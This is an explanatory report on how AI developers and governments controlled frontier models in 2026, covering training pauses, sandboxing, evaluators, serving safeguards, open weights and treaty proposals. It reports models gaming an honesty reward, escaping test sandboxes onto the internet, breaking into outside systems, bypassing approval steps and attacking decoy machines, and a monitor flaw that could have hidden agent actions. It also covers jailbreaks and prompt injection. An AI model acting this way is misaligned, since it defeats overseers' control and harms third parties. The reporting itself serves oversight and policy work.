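Pausing a run doesn't undo what the model has already learned. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, restarted from weights saved before the behavior appeared, and changed the environments. For a run on 29,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, three days would cost about $4.2 million. Restoring earlier weights may not be enough if the model has already produced data for other models or graded their answers, so OpenAI's guidelines say developers should be able to trace those uses.

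### Tools, networks and use by staff

OpenAI now thinks that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company separately isolates the model, the computer it runs on and the whole cluster, and has its strongest models continuously try to break out of this isolation. Work that doesn't meet the new security standard has to wait, and in August a significant number of jobs involving OpenAI's Astra model were still paused.

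Outside testers need a different arrangement because they run models on their own systems, often with safeguards reduced. Anthropic has asked these testers to keep hacking tests off the internet by default and to confirm the isolation before each test. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around the rules. During the test, a monitor should stop the model if it goes outside its permitted scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds that scope.

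Once employees use a model, it may have access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code, as OpenAI acknowledged in November. Isolation then protects less, and the developer relies more on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may look at the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This process extends an older rule in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability.

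Reviewers can only weigh the evidence that tests produce. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of its models in the 2026 incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The new tests should catch a repeat of those incidents, but they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

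### The pauses of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume one at a time. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026).

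On 20 September, despite the new protections, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI says its own monitor caught the incident, whereas Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July break-in. The better detection is encouraging, even though the isolation failed again.

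Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. The company had previously watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and the company began looking for such cases two days after OpenAI disclosed its own.

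Anthropic made some of its largest changes before the July incidents. In April, it froze training environments and started a security effort that took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. These changes are evidence that a developer may slow down without a public scandal to force it, although the main source for them is Anthropic's own account.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

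In September 2026, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic took the larger step first, on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. The terms for the two six-person teams differ a good deal:

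| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

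Apollo's project resembles a review of a safety case. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried to subvert controls during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

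Critics soon compared these terms with the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

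The blogger thezvi raises the most important objection to the checks described above in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator might find that a model behaves well but never learn that a manager approved its run without reading the safety case.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Despite limited access, they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A shared failure like this would undermine a safety case built on independent layers. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the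 fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary.

### How a habit becomes a duty

OpenAI could abolish its managers' vetoes at any time. The managers would have a duty to use them properly if someone outside the company could demand proof that they had and impose a penalty if they hadn't.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than the cost of leaving a large training cluster idle for a day, so a company that looked only at the fine might prefer paying it to following the framework. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

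OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet this law and the European Union's rules, and noted that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires. The framework's risk assessments cover models released to the public, but they cover models in internal use only in some cases. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, and the September escape happened during training. If OpenAI added its safety cases for training to the framework, California could hold the company to them for as long as they remained there.

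ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 involving a loss of control. No court has tested those claims yet. A lawsuit can make neglect expensive for a developer, but only after an incident has happened.

Audits could come sooner, and Illinois will require them annually from 2028. A 100-day training run can start and finish between two annual audits, so an auditor would have to reconstruct it from records. The auditor could use the written safety case to compare what the managers approved with the alerts and pauses that followed. The records would need protection against editing, and the auditor would need access to training as well as to released models.

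Experts quoted by CNA worry that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them. California's register of auditors could narrow that choice, though a developer might still pick the most lenient auditor on it.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It has no legal force, so a company that signed and then did nothing would risk embarrassment but not a fine. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord.

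### Whether voluntary checks survive competition

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, though missing a goal doesn't stop a training run.

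The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support. Suppose two fully hostile teams have both settled on a safety level of 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. If one team raises its safety to 1 and the other doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, and its expected payoff halves. The chance of disaster falls only to about 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins. In the model, caution by one team alone therefore greatly hurts that team's prospects but still makes the world slightly safer. Anthropic's stronger claim depends on the value of its safety research and influence, which the model leaves out.

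Later in 2026, OpenAI stopped training twice and held back a finished model while its rivals kept working, which suggests that developers do not always abandon voluntary checks. But the longest of these pauses lasted weeks, and they followed incidents that had put the company under political pressure. They are poor evidence of what a developer would do if a safety problem took a year to solve and nobody outside knew about it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, argues that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants laboratories to have the redundant protections of a nuclear plant or a busy airport, and doubts that new legislation would be enough.

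OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research at which resources would shift towards safety work or wider use of existing models. One of its criteria is that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. It also wants Congress to legislate for transparency about how developers manage these risks.

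Thresholds shared by all developers need a common measure, and on 30 November OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether the developer could still monitor its models reliably. OpenAI didn't say who would enforce the limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. The figures OpenAI has published for its own models come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

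## Controls on models after release

Checks before release find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. A developer that hosts its model instead of publishing the weights can keep looking for dangers after release. Its serving software can record each request, block it or send it to a different model. The developer can also change the safeguards or withdraw the model for all users at once.

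### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public in September 2026, to write code for breaking into a hospital's booking system. Companies differ in the details, but the request goes through roughly six steps:

1. The serving software identifies the account and checks which functions it may use.
2. A classifier, here a smaller AI system, examines the request for signs of danger.
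3. If the request passes, the model answers it, or declines because of its safety training.
4. Classifiers examine the answer as well and can block it.
5. The host stores the request and the answer for a limited time.
6. Software and staff search the stored records for misuse. They may suspend the account or, in serious cases, report the user to the police.

This request would probably get no further than the second step. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) go to one of the company's less capable Opus models, which has its own safeguards. A user who expected this might present the request as routine debugging. Even if that worked, the answer would contain attack code, which the output check might recognise.

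A jailbreak is a technique for getting around safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" against jailbreaks: the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that only slightly widens what the model will do yields harmless help. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5, the previous version, than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful help, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

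Screening alone is weak against persistent users. If a classifier stops a technique 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the host suspends the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance is under 10%. Records of earlier attempts therefore matter as much as the classifier's accuracy. The account check matters as much too, because without it a suspended user can open another account.

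The steps differ in how much they help against a developer's own mistakes:

| Step | Effect on a malicious user | Effect on a developer's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Makes it harder to return after a suspension | Almost none |
| Input screening | Stops openly dangerous requests | Keeps some requests away from a badly trained model |
| The model's own refusal | Stops some requests that the classifier missed | None if the training is what went wrong |
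| Output screening | Catches disguised requests | Catches a dangerous answer to an innocent question |
| Logging | Reveals an attack spread over many requests | Reveals failures that testing missed |
| Suspension | Stops one account | None, unless the host withdraws the model itself |

A developer can use logs to find its mistakes long after they happen. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic searched the records of more than 140,000 of its test runs in July 2026 and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A host can search the records of its customers' requests in the same way if it has kept them.

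### One model, several levels of access

Classifiers that block attackers also obstruct defenders, since both need to find and test security flaws. Anthropic therefore offers the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it. One access programme covers security work and another covers the life sciences. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets more help with biology, but the ordinary restrictions on hacking still apply.

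The company had reached this arrangement in stages. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of security specialists and software providers. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with the new classifiers, and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic admitted that these safeguards were too broad, and said it had accepted this to release the model quickly. A developer in a hurry can therefore use broad safeguards that block some customers instead of accepting more risk. Competition then pushes the developer to narrow the safeguards. By September, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers were intervening about 60% less per session, partly because the company now let the public use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws.

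OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra similarly. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra much more capable at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol and was being especially cautious after the Hugging Face break-in. The released version supports only defensive work, and OpenAI is gradually opening the advanced functions through a programme called Daybreak, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further for security research.

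| Model | Who can use it | Hacking-related work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The public | Finding flaws. Exploits and simulated break-ins go to an Opus model |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations, at first only American ones | Looser limits for security professionals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some organisations, at its launch in September 2026 | Defensive work only |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved security customers | Simulated break-ins and exploits, within the customer's authorisation |

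The vetting for GPT-6 Cyber is much stricter than an ordinary login. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), an individual researcher needs an invitation, proof of identity, a check that a live person is present, a legal declaration and a physical security key. Companies must use managed devices and give their staff as few permissions as possible. These rules are partly meant to guard against attackers stealing honest customers' accounts.

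GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Astra, the general model, scored 42.4%. Astra therefore seems to have most of the same skill, and its safeguards account for much of the difference in what customers can do with the two models. If those safeguards failed, the careful vetting of GPT-6 Cyber's customers would not help much.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding an honest user's instructions. OpenAI tested for this with decoy computers outside the assigned task. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 49.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is permitted to do, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The article cautions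 that independent verification of the company's results is limited.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order cited national security authorities and covered the company's foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

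The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only gotten Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the company's safety margin would normally block.

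Anthropic's account is the fullest one available, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the report. The comparison with other models is still a good argument, because outsiders can repeat it. It doesn't show that the government was wrong to worry, since a technique that unlocks harmless help might also unlock harmful help, and finding out takes time. But the government didn't specify the danger in its order, so Anthropic initially had to guess what to fix.

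The fix was a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

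During the suspension, customers could go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect. Engineers call this a rollback. A rollback works only if the host has kept the earlier version running, and it can't withdraw answers users have already received. Changing a classifier is a milder remedy, because it removes one ability and leaves the rest of the model in use.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for deciding how to respond to a jailbreak. It would measure how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law. That process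 could use a common scale, provided that the companies being judged didn't also do the scoring.

### Firms that build on another firm's model

Many people use a model through another company's product, so the host's decisions affect them too. After the June order, Vercel, which connects software developers to many companies' models, cut off Fable 5 for all its users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

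These downstream firms also make mistakes. Suppose a shop builds an assistant that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The shop might leave the secret key to its account in public code, which would let strangers send requests in its name. It might let the assistant read every customer's records when the assistant needs only one customer's. A customer could also hide an instruction in an email, such as an order to refund $5,000, and the model might obey it. This attack, called prompt injection, can do much more damage if the shop has set no limit on refunds.

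The host can prevent some of this by default. It can apply its classifiers to all traffic, whoever built the product, and accept requests only from networks the customer has approved, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber. It could also start every new agent with no permission to spend money or delete files. But it can't know that this shop never refunds more than $50, so the shop has to set that limit, preferably in the payment software, where the model can't change it. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1 still sometimes bypasses approval steps, so a shop shouldn't rely on the model to ask before acting.

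### Privacy and the record of conversations

An attacker can split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless, and the host can connect those requests only if it stores them. In June, Anthropic therefore began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. It promised to delete the data then in almost all cases, not to train models on it, and to log every time an employee looked at it.

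Stored records can harm privacy even if no one at Anthropic misuses them. A law firm's requests may contain its clients' secrets, and thieves could steal anything the host has stored, or a court could order the host to hand it over. Business customers objected, and Anthropic designed a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the records on cloud systems it controls, automated checks look for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects secrets well but is less effective against misuse by the customer itself, because its staff would be reviewing their own employer.

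Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no stored records. In June it had presented the 30-day rule as important for studying and stopping jailbreaks, so it has accepted some extra risk to keep these customers. The risk may be small if they are established companies that it knows well.

Reporting a user to the police is a more serious step than storing a conversation. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may do so if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. This is hard to do fairly because such crimes are rare. Suppose that ten of 10 million daily conversations contain a real plan for violence, and that software detects nine of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations a day, more than a thousand for each real plan it detects. Reporting every flagged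 conversation to the police would be indefensible, but checking them first requires employees to read thousands of private conversations.

The case for short storage and automated searches is therefore stronger than the case for routine reporting. A false alarm in an automated search may give the user a weaker answer, while a false report could lead to a police visit. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that companies may have to consider nationality checks after the June order, which would add identity documents to what a host stores. People who object to these measures can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

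### Why the controls end when the weights are public

All six steps depend on the host's software, so none of them applies to someone who has downloaded the weights. Only the model's training to refuse remains in a downloaded copy, and it is easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten chosen examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough.

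A more durable approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. Their models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than safety training usually withstands. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request. The method suits narrow, specialised knowledge better than it suits hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

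How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the lag averaged about three months, though that figure may be out of date. On some tasks there is no gap. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was among those that reproduced the Amazon researchers' results when Anthropic tested it. However, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 exceeds every other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If open models follow within months, the restrictions on hosted models give defenders that much time to repair their software.

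Some proposals would restrict open models, and one, Plan A, would ban new ones. Gomes argues that such restrictions may make the world less safe. Most countries can't train leading models. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have AI processors, so many governments and firms depend on weights that others have published. Gomes expects that if they lost access, they would turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds or suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody could audit what they did. He would rather let weights circulate and put the controls in the chips that run them.

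His evidence for this shift is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people get round restrictions, but they don't show what happens when a developer keeps a model's weights private. Most users might rent a hosted model, where the six steps apply.

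Gomes also points out that Qi's attack worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. This is a fair criticism of the service at the time, but a host can inspect the examples a customer submits, test the altered model and delete it. Nobody can do this to a copy on a stranger's computer. Controls in chips are years from wide use, and small models already run on consumer hardware without them. Gomes lists older hardware as an unsolved problem.

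His argument is strongest against restricting ordinary models, which have wide benefits and modest dangers. It is much weaker for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, since publication can't be undone. He allows for a compromise in which governments restrict some weights but subsidise access to monitored cloud services. This would meet much of the legitimate demand, though a country that wants independence from foreign providers might not accept it.

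### What the European Union can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The powers apply wherever the developer is based, and refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

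The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent these requests on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream firms. It asked developers about their security, use of outside testers and monitoring of released models. Diário de Notícias reports in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies replied, and that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from tests.

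In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already called this an investigation. But in November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, described investigations as a possible later step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December the Commission had announced no fine or market restriction under these powers. Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the Act requires developers to report them.

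The Commission may lack authority over the incidents that worry it most, in which models escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes lawyers who think this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. The Act does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, so the answer may depend on whether an accidental escape counts as one.

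European law is stronger against harmful products. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. App stores are useful for enforcement when an app runs on an open-weight model, because they can remove the app even though nobody can recall the weights. Removing the app doesn't stop someone who already has the weights and some technical skill.

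## National and international schemes that combine the controls

The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop a developer in another country from training a more dangerous one and selling it elsewhere. Any government that restrains only its own developers faces the same limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

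### Why restraint depends on rivals

A company or state may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so first, like the teams in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it signs an agreement depends largely on how much it would lose if the other side cheated.

Suppose a government gives an unrestrained race a value of 0, an agreement that both sides keep a value of 10, and an agreement that only it keeps a value of −20, because its rival would secretly pull ahead. If the chance that the rival complies is p, signing is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), so signing is better than racing only if p is more than two-thirds. Inspections that exposed cheating within weeks would let the government resume its own work sooner. If that cut its loss from 20 to 2, any chance of compliance above one in six would be enough. The values are invented, but they show why verification can be useful if it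 exposes cheating before the cheat gains much, even if it can't make cheating impossible.

The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may need no new technology, because companies can rely on their country's courts to punish rivals that break the rules. States have no such court to enforce agreements between them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with certain preparations, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than problems arms inspectors have already managed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The necessary preparations have barely begun. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 50 people worldwide work on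 technical verification, and considers even that number optimistic.

### Plan A

In July 2026 a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the plan is adopted in order to test whether its details would work.

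Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, describes its main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would then search for the chips already in use. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and sales records should lead to most of the remaining chips. The planners expect the search to find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would move these chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which auditors from the other country could inspect.

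No one has come close to that coverage. Epoch AI has traced 78% of frontier chips to an owner and only 15% to a building. Governments could demand sales records that outside researchers never see, which should close much of the gap. But a government that wanted to hide chips could falsify its own records.

Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

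Companies would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the model designs, training methods and alignment techniques (ways of making a model pursue the goals its makers intend) used in frontier training data centres would be made public. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and neither country would have to guess what the other was training. In the scenario, the ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s and then stays for some years at about the level of the most gifted humans, while researchers use models at that level to work on alignment.

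Under a deal between the United States and China, each country would hold off-switches for any computing capacity the other built afterwards. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory. Either way, a country that abandoned the deal would lose the capacity it had gained from it.

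### What Plan A assumes

The schedule depends on how many chips remain undetected. *additional research for plan a*, a follow-up post by one of the planners, includes a discussion in which a reader quotes their estimate that China could secretly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start. This 80% interval assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its side competently. Coverage of 98.5% leaves 1.5% unaccounted for, which is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

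The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. At 40% utilisation, that many could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 H100s, so hiding all 1.5 million would take at least 150 smaller sites, or fewer with more efficient chips. A hidden project could train a large model, but the planners claim that for more than a decade it would progress too slowly to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have far more compute for experiments.

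Publishing research weakens that claim, because a hidden project could copy every new method. The planners answer that the two governments should restrain new algorithms, which spread to hidden projects, and let most progress come from adding chips, which don't. Tom Davidson objects that this leaves a growing stock of "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn all the extra chips to the held-back research if the agreement collapsed. The off-switches are meant to prevent this, but they work only if somebody uses them in time.

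*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if one country in the scenario thinks the other is doing something unsafe, it can destroy the other's most valuable investments, and the other can retaliate. The critique finds no agreed way to settle the dispute after a country complains and before it takes that step. This seems a serious omission, because many disputes would concern ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained power reading. Arms-control treaties usually have a standing body to deal with such questions, and the planners could add one without changing the rest of the plan.

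Another assumption, Alexander writes, is that the data centres' network connections would be so slow that stealing a model's weights would take decades. To make copying a one-terabyte model take 20 years, a site could send out no more than about 13 kilobits a second. At roughly 16 bits per token, that is about 800 tokens a second for all the site's customers. A site that served millions of people would have to send much more, and check that nobody had hidden weights in the answers.

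Alexander thinks China might agree because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. The planners are less hopeful about the United States. One of them writes in the follow-up post that the plan probably won't happen, since it needs the American government to abandon the status quo.

### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI researchers' *International Agreement* would stop the AI race instead of limiting its speed. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 36 times as much computation as that limit allows. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. People could keep using today's models, and developers could still work on narrow systems such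 as self-driving cars.

Under the agreement, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. One small group could therefore cross the lower threshold undetected, but would take too long to reach the upper one to be useful. Eighteen groups working together over the internet could reach the upper threshold in about 100 days, with chips worth $9 million. Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates that the largest decentralised run so far used a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, the decentralised run used about 10^24, which is the upper threshold. Governments would have to rely on police work, intelligence, electricity records and whistleblowers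 to find a network of unmonitored groups.

Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft agreement, which covers chip use, would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the monitored chips. It also lists tamper-proof cameras; measurements of power, heat and network traffic; and a facility where inspectors could repeat declared work to see whether they got the same result. Counting FLOP alone wouldn't be enough. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP.

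Better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit on training compute. The Institute for Progress reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient or verification harder. The researchers believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

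| | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
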